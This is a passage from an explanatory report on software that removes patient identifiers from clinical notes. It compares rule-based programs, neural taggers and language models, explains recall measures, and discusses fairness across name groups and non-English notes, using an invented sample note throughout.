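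This default protects against names that nobody thought to list. It would remove "Harrow" even if no list of places contained it, and it would remove a misspelling such as "Parkinsen". It also removes useful text. Numbers aren't checked against the list of safe words, so "25/100" would stay only if it matched a safe pattern for doses, which would be more likely if "mg" followed it. "Footbridge" could also be removed, since it may not be common enough to be on the list, and this would hide part of Ellen Parkinson's story only by chance.

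Most of Philter's wrong deletions came from the part-of-speech tool, which often mislabelled capitalised words at the start of sentences as proper nouns. Such errors matter because many names are also medical terms or common English words. Norgeot and colleagues found 16,095 such names in US public records.

An advantage of rule-based programs is that a hospital can find out why they made a mistake. According to PhysioNet's manual for deid, the program's log gives the position of every candidate identifier and marks the ones it rejected. A hospital that finds "Daniel" in a cleaned note can see whether deid failed to flag the word or flagged it and then rejected it, and can then change the relevant rule.

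### Matching against the patient's record

Many programs, including CogStack and CRATE, search a note for details that the hospital already has on file for the patient. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (Datta, Posada and colleagues, 2020) introduced Stanford's TiDE, which combines this search with pattern matching and a trained name detector. Older programs sometimes took the patient's details from the document itself. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* describes how De-ID, for example, reads the patient's name from the header of a report and looks for it in the body.

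In the sample note, this search would find Ellen Parkinson's name, record number and town. It would find Daniel's name and telephone number only if the hospital had listed him as a contact. The search can also match a surname by coincidence, as in "Parkinson's disease".

Norgeot and colleagues decided against adding the hospital's patient names to Philter. Even after cleaning, the lists of these names matched only 80% of the name identifiers in the notes, partly because notes also name relatives and partly because of misspellings. The lists also contained drug names that someone had entered as patients' names.

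Using the patient and caregiver names stored with a note helps more when the other detectors miss more identifiers. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes from Antwerp University Hospital in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*. Adding the stored names raised the recall of a rule-based program from 78.5% to 88.0%, but that of a neural network only from 98.8% to 98.9%.

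### Neural taggers

Named-entity recognition (NER) labels the words in a text that are names, places, dates and similar items. Developers collect notes in which people have marked the identifiers and train a program to reproduce the marks, instead of writing rules for it to follow. The program gives every token a tag: B for the first token of an identifier, I for a later token inside it, and O for a token outside any identifier.

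| Dr | Alan | Reyes | . | Retired | county | judge | from | Harrow | Mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-NAME | I-NAME | O | O | O | O | O | B-PLACE | I-PLACE |

The separate B tag distinguishes identifiers that stand side by side. Without it, two names in a row would look like one long name.

For each token, the network computes a probability for every possible tag. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one token, this loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave the correct tag. If the network correctly tags "Daniel" as B-NAME with a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives that tag a probability of only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

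Early taggers, called conditional random fields, relied mainly on clues that developers chose by hand, such as whether a word has a capital letter or follows "Dr". They scored all the tags in a sentence together. According to *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, the original TiDE used a conditional random field to find names and places.

Recurrent neural networks learn the clues from the training notes. They process a sentence one word at a time, usually in both directions, and update a numerical summary of the words read so far. When such a network reaches "Daniel", the forward summary includes "Son" and the backward summary includes the telephone number and "brought her in". Information from distant words tends to fade as the summary is updated.

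BERT-type models are transformers, which compare all the tokens in a stretch of text directly. Each layer computes a new representation of a token as a mixture of the others, weighted by their relevance to it. "Disease" can therefore strongly affect the representation of "Parkinson" beside it, while "Ellen" affects the earlier mention, so the tagger can mark the surname and leave the diagnosis unmarked. These models also need fewer marked notes, because developers first train them to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text.

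Many BERT-type models accept only 512 tokens at once, so programs cut long notes into overlapping windows. MedDeID, built by Hellemans and colleagues, overlaps the windows by 64 tokens and averages the scores for the tokens they share. The overlap gives a name at the edge of one window more context in the next.

A tagger can find only the kinds of detail its training labels cover. Stanford's researchers use nine categories, none of which covers occupations, so their tagger has no label for "retired county judge". MedDeID has labels for professions and for exceptional identifying content, and could in principle mark both the judgeship and the footbridge collapse. How reliably it does so depends on how many such details its training notes contain.

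### OpenAI Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a small tagger that anyone can download and run on a laptop. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), dated 22 April, developers first trained a generative language model to predict the next token. They then replaced its output layer with one that assigns privacy labels, let each token use context on both sides, and trained the model on labelled examples. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one token, and it labels a whole text in one pass.

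Its eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four tags, which mark the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of a single token. With the "outside" tag, there are 33 possible tags for each token.

Choosing the best tag for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose that the model gives these invented scores to "Harrow Mills", using the tags for an address:

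| Token | Begin | Inside | End | Single | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mills | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The highest scores are "begin" for "Harrow" and "outside" for "Mills", but a span that begins must also end. Privacy Filter therefore looks for the best valid sequence. If the next token lies outside any identifier, "begin, end" scores 3.4, "single, outside" scores 2.3 and "outside, outside" scores 2.1, so the whole town is removed. In general, the program maximises

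score = Σ (score of each token's tag) + Σ (score of each move from one tag to the next),

with invalid moves forbidden. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence without trying them all. It works from left to right and keeps only the best path to each tag. Users can change the scores for moves between tags. A bonus for starting a span makes the program remove more text, which raises recall at the cost of precision.

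Privacy Filter depends heavily on nearby words. On artificial sentences, it found 92% of telephone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before them, 57% when the clue came after, and 32% with no clue. In the sample note, the only words before the number are "Son Daniel", which may not be enough for Privacy Filter to find it, though a simple pattern match would.

The categories also fit clinical notes poorly. They don't include ages or hospitals, and the date category covers dates that identify a private person, so it is unclear whether an admission date counts. The model applies this definition loosely even in the example in OpenAI's announcement, where it masks the date of a product launch. OpenAI recommends further training and human review for medical use. Training on a tenth of one artificial set of medical and legal questions raised F1 from 54.5% to 96.2%, so further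 training can help a great deal, although real notes are likely to be harder.

### Language models: rewriting the note or listing the identifiers

A general language model needs no special training to attempt the task. A hospital can describe what it wants removed and ask for the cleaned note. The model then has to generate the entire note again, including all the clinical text that should stay the same. It chooses each token by probability, as vision-language models do when they transcribe a page, and nothing forces it to copy exactly. It might turn one sentence of the sample note into this:

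> Known haemophilia A and [NAME]'s disease, on carbidopa-levodopa 25/100 twice daily.

The text reads well, but it has lost the name of the neurological disease, one daily dose of its treatment, and the word "acquired". Without that word, the bleeding disorder reads as the inherited form, which doctors treat differently. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) mention invented text as a risk of DeID-GPT, an early de-identification system based on GPT-4.

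A safer method is to ask the model only for a list of identifiers. Ordinary code then finds and replaces each item in the original note. The model never writes the final text, so it cannot change a dose or add a symptom. It can still cause a wrong deletion, for example by listing "haemophilia A" as a name, but reviewers can see every such deletion in the list.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit that works this way. DeidSharp splits the note into pieces of 2,000 characters and sends them to a language model on the hospital's own computer. The pieces overlap by 200 characters so that a name at a boundary appears whole in at least one piece. The model must return a list that pairs the text of each identifier with its category. DeidSharp then searches the note for each identifier as a whole word or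 phrase, replaces it wherever it occurs, and ignores any that it can't find.

DeidSharp ignores any item the model lists that doesn't appear exactly in the note. This does no harm if the model invents a name, such as "Margaret", that appears nowhere in the sample note. But if the model guesses the son's surname and lists "Daniel Parkinson", DeidSharp would ignore that too, and "Daniel" would remain in the note unless another detector found it. A safer program would report unmatched items to a reviewer, since some of them are probably distorted versions of real identifiers.

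The search can also remove too much. If the model correctly lists "Parkinson" as a surname, a search for that word would probably also find it in "Parkinson's disease". Asking the model to include some surrounding text would help the program tell the two apart.

Language models usually take much longer than taggers. On the same graphics card, Hellemans and colleagues' tagger processed 300 hospital notes in 18 seconds, while the language model Qwen3-8B took more than three hours. The gap depends on the software and the length of the notes. Burkin's larger model took 0.4 seconds for a nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary. These speeds are fast enough for a research study, but a tagger is far more practical for an archive of many millions of notes.

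### Combining detectors

Different detectors make different mistakes, so many programs use several. A program can remove everything that any detector finds (the union), or only what at least two detectors find. This table shows invented results for part of the sample note.

| Text | Patterns and lists | Neural tagger | Language model | Union | At least two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Found | Found | Found | Removed | Removed |
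| 603-555-0143 | Found | Missed | Found | Removed | Removed |
| Harrow Mills | Missed | Found | Missed | Removed | Stays |
| Parkinson's (disease) | Marked | Not marked | Not marked | Wrongly removed | Stays |

Removing everything that any detector flags (the union) hides the town but also deletes the diagnosis. If the software removes only what the detectors agree on, the diagnosis is kept, but the town stays in the note. Most hospitals should prefer the union, because finding as many identifiers as possible matters most for privacy.

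DeidSharp uses the union. In Burkin's development tests on one set of nursing notes, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers, a BERT-type tagger found 87.0%, and their union found 98.7%. The two overlapped on about 83.9% of identifiers (95.6 + 87.0 − 98.7), so requiring them to agree would have missed about one in six. The tagger was most useful for places, where it found 19 of the 23 that the language model had missed. But precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1% for the union.

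If the two detectors' misses had been independent, the two together would have missed only about 0.6% of identifiers (4.4% × 13.0%). They missed 1.3%, presumably because some identifiers are hard for both. Adding more detectors of a similar kind will therefore usually help less than multiplying their miss rates would imply.

Patterns add little to a good neural tagger on typical notes. When Posada and colleagues added them to their tagger in TIDE 2.0, overall recall changed by less than half a percentage point on each of two collections. Hospitals still have reason to keep patterns because they give the same result every time, and a hospital can write one for its own record numbers in a few minutes without training a model.

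A combined program also has to handle failures. If the language model runs out of memory and returns nothing, a poorly designed program may treat the empty output as "no identifiers found" and release the note. DeidSharp instead stops the whole run if any detector fails. It also has a final check that blocks the release of any note that still contains a known name or number. Burkin could not test this check because the test notes came without the patients' structured records.

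A language model can also review what a detector has found and reject the mistakes. In Burkin's tests, this worked only when the model was limited in what it could reject. When it could reject anything the detector had marked, precision rose by 18.7 percentage points, but the model also rejected the names of real hospitals and wards. When Burkin barred it from rejecting places and organisations, precision still rose by 11.9 points, and the model wrongly rejected only two of 844 identifiers.

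When the same language model reviewed its own findings, it rejected so many real identifiers that recall fell by 24.6 points, while precision rose by only 3.3. This suggests that a model's answers to "which words identify the patient?" and "does this word identify the patient?" can differ greatly. A checker that can only add spans would avoid this loss of recall, but it would not improve precision.

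### Training a detector without sharing notes

Training a tagger requires thousands of marked notes, but hospitals cannot share notes that contain real identifiers, and marking them by hand is slow. One solution, known as distillation, is to have a large language model mark the notes and then train a small tagger on the results.

SHIELD is a Stanford project that did this and also produced a new test collection. For variety, Posada and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly picked notes from under-represented patient groups and document types. A language model suggested identifiers, two people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The collection has 1,381 notes and 10,229 identifiers, which the researchers replaced with invented ones. Because the reviewers started from the model's suggestions, they may have overlooked some identifiers it missed, which would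 make the recall of similar models look better than it is.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "teacher", list the identifiers in about 13,000 other notes from the hospital. They converted its answers into begin, inside and outside tags and used these to train two small "student" models. The better student, based on DeBERTa v3, found 88% of the identifiers in the test collection with 89% precision. With the nine categories weighted equally, its average recall was 81%, compared with 90% for the teacher, and it had lower recall than the teacher in every category. The teacher and this student both did worst on locations, finding 66% and 55% of them respectively, so distillation is unlikely to fix the teacher's weaknesses.

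The student model's main advantage is its low cost. Posada and colleagues estimate that processing Stanford's archive of about 158 billion tokens with Gemini would cost roughly $694,000, while the student runs on the hospital's own computers at very little extra cost per note. However, it found only 39% of hospital names in notes from another institution, compared with 79% at Stanford.

Distillation reduces the exposure of real notes but does not necessarily eliminate it. Posada and colleagues report in their TIDE 2.0 paper that the teacher processed notes containing identifiers through a cloud service, under a business associate agreement. A hospital could avoid this by running an open-weight teacher on its own computers, such as GPT-OSS 120B, which had comparable results in the SHIELD tests. The student also learned from real notes, and Stanford has released it to other researchers without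 testing whether it memorised any identifiers.

MedDeID can be used to train software without any real notes. Its generator takes a medical scenario from Synthea, a program that simulates patients, and adds invented names, addresses and numbers from regional lists. A language model turns these into a clinical note and puts markers around each identifier. The generator then removes the markers and records where each identifier starts and ends, so nobody has to find them by hand. Hellemans and colleagues included text that looks identifying but isn't, such as laboratory results, device numbers and diseases named after people. They also varied the format of the notes, even where this made them less realistic.

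To see how much real notes would add, they trained two Dutch taggers of the same design, one on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other only on synthetic notes. They tested both taggers on other notes from the hospital and on notes from a general practice, measuring recall as the share of identifying characters that each tagger found.

| Test notes | Trained on hospital notes | Trained on synthetic notes |
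|---|---|---|
| 300 hospital notes | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 general-practice notes | 87.0% | 90.3% |

The hospital-trained tagger did better at its own hospital, where its recall was close to that of the two doctors who had marked the test notes. The other tagger did better on notes from general practice, probably because a tagger trained on real notes from one hospital also learns that hospital's habits. When the researchers changed only the format of patients' names in a set of synthetic test notes, the hospital-trained tagger lost 19.2 points of recall. The other tagger never lost more than 4.6 points in any of their similar tests.

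The synthetic-trained tagger also had drawbacks. In general practice, it removed 1.22% of the non-identifying text, compared with 0.29% for the hospital-trained tagger, and it more often put an identifier in the wrong category. All the general-practice notes came from one practice and a single doctor marked them, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. Hellemans and colleagues did not train a tagger on a mixture of real and synthetic notes, which might combine the strengths of both.

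They also trained an English tagger on synthetic notes. It found 99.7% and 98.9% of identifying characters in two outside test collections, but both collections were also synthetic, and such scores can overstate how well a tagger works on real notes. The Dutch tagger trained on synthetic notes found 99.8% of identifying characters in synthetic notes but only 90.3% in real notes from general practice. A hospital would therefore need to test the English tagger on its own notes before relying on it.

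## How many identifiers do current systems miss?

If misses are independent, a program with 99% recall leaves at least one identifier in about a tenth of notes that have ten each. Some notes contain far more. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested software at a children's hospital in Houston on 100 cancer notes with 5,322 marked identifiers, or about 53 per note. At 99% recall, about 41% of such notes would keep at least one identifier (1 − 0.99^53). Reducing that share to below 5% would require recall above 99.9%.

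If each note had only two identifiers, the same program would leave an identifier in about 2% of the notes. A hospital can't learn much from a recall figure unless it knows how many identifiers its notes contain.

### One result, several scores

Studies also count misses in different ways. Suppose a program removes every other identifier in Ellen Parkinson's note but replaces only "Mills" in the town name "Harrow Mills". Anyone who knows the area could still recognize the town from "Harrow".

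| Score | What counts as found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Span recall, any overlap | An identifier that the program removed at least partly | 10 of 10 |
| Span recall, exact | An identifier that the program removed from start to end | 9 of 10 |
| Character recall | Each character, including spaces | 83 of 90 (92%) |
| Whole-note recall | A note with no identifier left | 0 of 1 |

The gap between these scores can be large. On one set of discharge summaries, Burkin found that Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of identifiers but only 83.3% of their characters. Palacios and colleagues count a partly masked identifier as missed. Hellemans and colleagues count characters but ignore those that identify nobody, such as the spaces and country prefix in a telephone number.

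Whole-note recall is the measure closest to what a patient would want to know. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) reported it alongside the usual scores in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, to remove identifiers from nurses' notes at the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital, and tested it on 3,000 randomly chosen notes. Of these, 935 contained identifiers, 1,919 in total.

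The model found 96.3% of the identifiers, but it missed at least one in 63 of the 935 notes that contained any. A hospital could truthfully report that identifiers remained in 6.7% of the notes that had them or in 2.1% of all the notes, or that the model fully cleaned 93.3% of the notes with identifiers.

In most of the 63 notes, the identifiers that remained were less revealing than a patient's name. Places remained in 44 notes, usually the name of a hospital or care facility, and dates in 14. People's names remained in four, and only one of those was a patient's. The model had labelled 29 of the notes as entirely free of identifiers, so it removed nothing from them. The scores are probably slightly too high because the researchers used the test notes to decide which stage of training to report.

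The Bordeaux results also let us check the assumption that misses are independent. So do the results in *Morpheus*, where Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) tested a Greek program on 500 artificial discharge notes. The predicted shares in this table come from the same calculation as above.

| Test | Identifiers per note | Recall | Predicted share of notes with a miss | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
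| Bordeaux, notes with identifiers | 2.1 | 96.3% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Morpheus | 15.9 | 96.6% | 42% | 42% |
| Houston, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53 | 98.3% | 60% | About 40% |

The calculation works well for the first two tests but is too pessimistic for the Houston study. Notes there ranged from 91 to 32,767 characters, so a few long notes probably contained many of the misses. Long notes may also be harder to clean. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) found that recall fell as notes got longer and mentioned more people. Still, with only general instructions, none of the eight language models in the Houston study fully cleaned more than 65% of the notes.

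### Local names at a Texas hospital

Palacios and colleagues drew their notes at random from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers and names 22%. The researchers gave each language model the list of HIPAA identifiers and asked it to replace each identifier in the note with a label. They ran the models in May and June 2026 through Amazon's cloud service, under a business associate agreement. For comparison, they ran Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, a free neural tagger.

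| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | About 88% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| TiDE | 75.9% | About 80% |

The researchers didn't give TiDE the patients' known details, which it normally searches for. This put it at a disadvantage, but may not explain much of the gap. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE found 97.1% of identifiers with those details and 97.6% without them, more than any of the language models found. The neurology notes contained mostly ordinary names, dates and numbers, while the cancer notes were full of local shorthand.

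The language models also had trouble with local shorthand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers in one run, 61 of them specific to the hospital. These were 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, such as "Mark Wallace Tower", and eight codes for departments and clinics. A model with only the HIPAA list to work from can mistake "TCH" for a medical abbreviation.

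The researchers then added four categories to the instructions: staff names beside credentials, pager numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. With these additions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. Over five runs, its average recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also removed more clinical text. A third version of the instructions added examples of text to leave alone, such as drug doses and clock times. This raised precision to 82.9% but lowered recall to 96.9%.

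The 48 recovered identifiers show how well a hospital can correct errors it already knows about. The researchers found the missing categories by studying these same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes could be smaller. Local names made up less than a third of the misses, and the other 150 were mostly ordinary identifiers that the original instructions already covered.

Instructions that improve one model's results can worsen another's. The four added categories reduced MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14.1 points. GPT-oss-120B's precision was 19.8% with the original instructions but 92.4% with the third version. A hospital that changes its model therefore needs to retest its instructions, even if they worked well with the previous model.

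Using several models or steps helped little. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 such designs, and none had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the third set of instructions. On ten of the notes, a vote among three models found 98.6% of identifiers, compared with 98.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, but it also wrongly removed more text. About a fifth of the identifiers that the four best models missed were missed by all four, so no vote among those models could recover them. These were often partial dates or local names.

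### What higher recall costs

Burkin tested DeidSharp, the toolkit that combines patterns, a neural tagger and a local language model, on two collections from a Boston hospital. One had 1,307 short nursing notes with 889 identifiers, and the other had 494 discharge summaries with 29,023. All the identifiers were invented replacements for real ones. This table gives span recall, counting an identifier as found if DeidSharp marked any part of it.

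| Program | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, all detectors | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp, without the tagger | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
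| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

With all its detectors, DeidSharp missed only ten identifiers in the nursing notes, but nearly half of its removals were wrong. Because most nursing notes contain at most one identifier, these wrong removals affected just 0.57% of the remaining text. Without the tagger, DeidSharp missed 31 identifiers and removed 0.15% of the remaining text. For most research, finding 21 more identifiers seems worth the extra deletions. Having the language model check its own findings is not a good way to avoid these deletions, because it lowered recall by 24.6 points in the development tests.

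In the discharge summaries, DeidSharp missed 1,371 identifiers, or almost three per summary. However, this result depends heavily on how Burkin built the collection. The hospital had replaced every identifier with a blank, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented details that suited the surrounding words. Where the words gave no clue, he inserted a name, because the 100 such blanks he checked had all stood for names. DeidSharp found only 89.2% of these names but 99.96% of all other identifiers, so almost all the identifiers it missed were names with little context to suggest them.

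The older programs did better than their age might suggest. The deid program was built around these same nursing notes, and DeidSharp's small lead over it could be due to chance. Philter fully or partly removed more identifiers in the discharge summaries than any other program, though the removal was often partial. Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds or more of the identifiers in both collections, which supports OpenAI's advice to train it further before medical use. Hellemans and colleagues measured a much higher recall of 72.1% for Privacy Filter on Dutch hospital notes, but they calculated recall by character and applied their own rules to complete its detections.

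Burkin wrote down his main comparisons before the final test, which makes selective reporting harder, but he had already seen earlier results on the same notes and was testing his own software. Independent tests at other hospitals would be more convincing.

### People miss identifiers too

Doctors and nurses who mark notes by hand also overlook identifiers. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, compared software with clinicians on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford University Hospitals. Two clinicians marked each record and settled their disagreements by discussion. The clinician's score is still a useful reference point, although the software's scores are mainly of historical interest because the researchers ran it between April and June 2024.

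| Reader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician, judged against another | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, after training on local records | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, with five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 8B had the highest recall only because it removed so much of the text. The records also provide little evidence of how well the systems find patients' own names, because only 31 of the 6,901 marked name words belonged to patients or relatives. Nearly all the others belonged to staff.

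The two clinicians disagreed only when one of them had overlooked a word. Once someone pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier. Two doctors who marked Dutch hospital notes for Hellemans and colleagues had similar scores, with recall of 98.8% and 98.5%. These figures may be too high, because the doctors were judged against a gold standard they had helped to make.

If both annotators overlook an identifier, it will be missing from the gold standard used to score programs. A program that also misses the identifier is not penalized, so its measured recall is too high. If a program does remove the identifier, the removal is counted as a false positive, which makes the program's measured precision too low.

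The clearest example is the Houston study, where the language models flagged 414 pieces of text that looked like identifiers but were missing from the gold standard. Palacios and colleagues chose the ten notes where the models and the annotators differed most and asked an expert to review 49 of the disputed detections, all of which the expert confirmed. These covered 22 local terms, including operating room codes, that the annotators had missed despite being trained to spot local identifiers.

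The researchers then marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall with the basic instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. With the four added categories, its recall was 98.0%. Most of the benefit of naming local identifiers had not shown up in scores based on the original gold standard.

The ten notes were the ones most likely to contain overlooked identifiers, and the expert reviewed only text that a model had flagged. The results therefore do not show that all 414 detections were correct, or that recall across the 100 notes was about 85%. Identifiers that both the models and the annotators missed were not counted.

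In Bordeaux, Dorémus and colleagues ran a similar search for such errors and found nine identifiers their annotators had missed. Adding them to the original 1,919 barely changed the results. People can probably mark identifiers more easily in short notes with ordinary names and dates than in long notes full of local codes.

### From one set of notes to another

A program's performance can vary widely between departments. In Oxford, GPT-4 had an F1 of 94.9% on general pathology reports but 67.2% on X-ray reports of bones and joints. Kuo and colleagues note that the pathology reports followed a template, while the X-ray reports were free text and mentioned many fractures named after people.

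General-practice notes were difficult for all the programs Hellemans and colleagues tested. The recall of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, fell from 84.2% on hospital notes to 60.8% on notes from one Belgian practice. The recall of DEDUCE, a rule-based Dutch program, fell from 75.9% to 57.2%. Differences in how doctors marked identifiers in the two sets may account for part of the drop.

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They trained a BERT tagger on discharge summaries from Boston and tested it on referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta, and vice versa. Recall was 98% both times. Qwen 2.5 7B did much worse. After training on the letters, it found 90% of identifiers in other letters but only 64% in the discharge summaries.

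This test was easier than moving a system to a new hospital, because the researchers had filled both collections with invented identifiers from the same software. The notes differed in style, but their names, addresses and record numbers followed the same patterns, which would also change at a new hospital.

Training a system on local notes can improve its recall for one type of identifier and reduce it for another. Before this training, AnonCAT found only 23.6% of telephone numbers in the Oxford records because it did not recognise internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on 365 records, it found 98.7%, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, possibly because it lost some of what it had learned earlier.

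Hospitals can check a program's output on a sample of their own notes, but finding no identifiers in the sample doesn't rule them out in the remaining notes. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes an audit of 400 de-identified records of Japanese cancer patients, in which two reviewers found no direct identifiers. According to the paper, some may remain in records outside the sample. If the sample was random and the reviewers overlooked nothing, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the share of records with a direct identifier at 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, with 95% confidence. In an archive of a million records, that would be up to 7,500 records.

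### Whose names do programs miss?

Average recall can be high even when some patients are much less protected than others. Suppose a program finds 99.5% of identifiers for 90% of patients but only 94.5% for the other 10%. Its overall recall is 99%. If each note has ten identifiers and misses are independent, about 5% of notes in the first group would still contain at least one identifier, compared with 43% in the second.

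Xiao and colleagues tested whether nine programs in use in 2023 missed some groups' names more often than others. They filled 100 discharge notes with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were common. This produced 16,000 test notes, with versions of the same note differing only in their names. On average, the programs found rare names associated with White Americans more often than moderately common names associated with Asian Americans. Differences between men's and women's names were small.

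Some of the hardest names to detect contained English words, including the two that programs missed most often, "An Dizon" and "An Son". To see whether this explained the racial gap, the researchers repeated the test using only first names with another meaning, such as "Faith", "Ivory" and "Young". The ranking of the groups stayed roughly the same for most programs, so ambiguous names explain some of the misses but probably not the gap.

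Training NeuroNER, a neural tagger, on clinical notes with varied names raised its recall from 95.3% to 97.8% and cut its racial gap by more than half. Training it on the same kind of notes with only popular names lowered its recall to 86.5% and widened both the racial gap and the gap between common and rare names.

Newer taggers have the same weakness. Zambare and colleagues trained several on English notes with American identifiers, then replaced those identifiers with names, addresses and telephone numbers typical of speakers of other languages. BERT found 99% of the American identifiers but only 83% of the French ones, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish ones and 75% of the Bengali ones. Llama 3.3 70B found at least 95% in every group but removed far more ordinary text. Recall for men's and women's names usually differed by less than five percentage points.

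Adding varied identifiers to the training notes closed most of the gap. BERT then found more than 99% of identifiers in every group. Even when the researchers left the group they were testing out of the training notes, BERT found between 97.5% and 99.7%. This suggests that the training notes don't need to include every naming tradition, as long as they include several. But the invented identifiers came from fairly small lists, so real names may be harder to find.

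There is little evidence on whether the newest language models miss more identifiers for some groups of patients than for others. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups because they had not collected the details needed to define them. Other researchers could compare groups without those details by inserting different names into the same notes, as Xiao and colleagues did.

### Other languages

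Most research on de-identification uses English notes. *ClinFly* describes a program that processes medical reports in other languages. In a test on 50 reports, the program missed only six of 449 identifiers, but three of the six were the maiden names of patients' mothers.

Morpheus appears to be the first published de-identification system for Greek notes. Rorris and colleagues built it from English detectors, a general name detector, and Greek rules and word lists. Because they could not share real notes, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 500 discharge notes in Greek hospital layouts, and two clinicians corrected the marked identifiers.

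Morpheus removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers, but 210 of the 500 notes still contained at least one. The seriousness of these misses depends on which identifiers remained.

| What remained | Identifiers | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Any identifier | 271 | 42.0% |
| The name or address of a hospital | 199 | 36.0% |
| Any detail linked to the patient | 72 | 10.4% |
| A complete detail linked to the patient | 3 | 0.6% |

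Morpheus removed only 72.9% of hospital names, and most of its misses occurred because it left part of the letterhead in place. Rorris and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems because Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove their own names. Palacios and colleagues, however, count local abbreviations and building names as identifiers under Safe Harbor's catch-all category. Rorris and colleagues' reading fits the text of Safe Harbor's list better, but a hospital's name does narrow down who a patient could be, especially if the patient has a rare disease.

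The three complete details were two relatives' telephone numbers and the surname of a patient's companion. According to Rorris and colleagues, no patient's own full name or other complete identifier remained. But the companion's surname was the feminine form of the patient's, so a Greek reader could easily work out the patient's surname. A test that checks only for exact copies of identifiers would miss this.

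A score can also change dramatically depending on which identifiers a system is meant to remove. A German system based on a language model removed 99.2% of identifying characters, but its targets did not include dates of care, clinicians' names or hospital details. If Rorris and colleagues had not counted dates of care and hospital details, Morpheus would have had 17 misses instead of 271.

Morpheus has a final safety scan that searches the cleaned text for identifiers with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers and postcodes. It flagged both telephone numbers that Morpheus had missed, but none of the other 269 missed identifiers. The scan was unlikely to find hospital names, which have no such format, but it also missed two postcodes and three street addresses that it should have caught. A hospital that relied on the scan to choose notes for human review would have been warned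 about fewer than 1% of the identifiers that Morpheus missed.

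## What replaces an identifier, and what clinical information is lost?

Once software has found the identifiers in a note, it must delete or replace them. The choice affects how useful the note remains and how easily a reader can spot an identifier the software missed. This table shows part of Ellen Parkinson's note with several kinds of replacement.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ellen Parkinson, MRN 4471902. Admitted 14 March 2025 under Dr Alan Reyes. Son Daniel brought her in. Surgery delayed to 17 March. |
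| Deletion | ___, MRN ___. Admitted ___ under Dr ___. Son ___ brought her in. Surgery delayed to ___. |
| Placeholders | [PATIENT], MRN [ID]. Admitted [DATE] under Dr [DOCTOR]. Son [RELATIVE] brought her in. Surgery delayed to [DATE]. |
| Surrogates | Joan Whitlock, MRN 8206315. Admitted 9 June 2025 under Dr Peter Lund. Son Mark brought her in. Surgery delayed to 2 May. |
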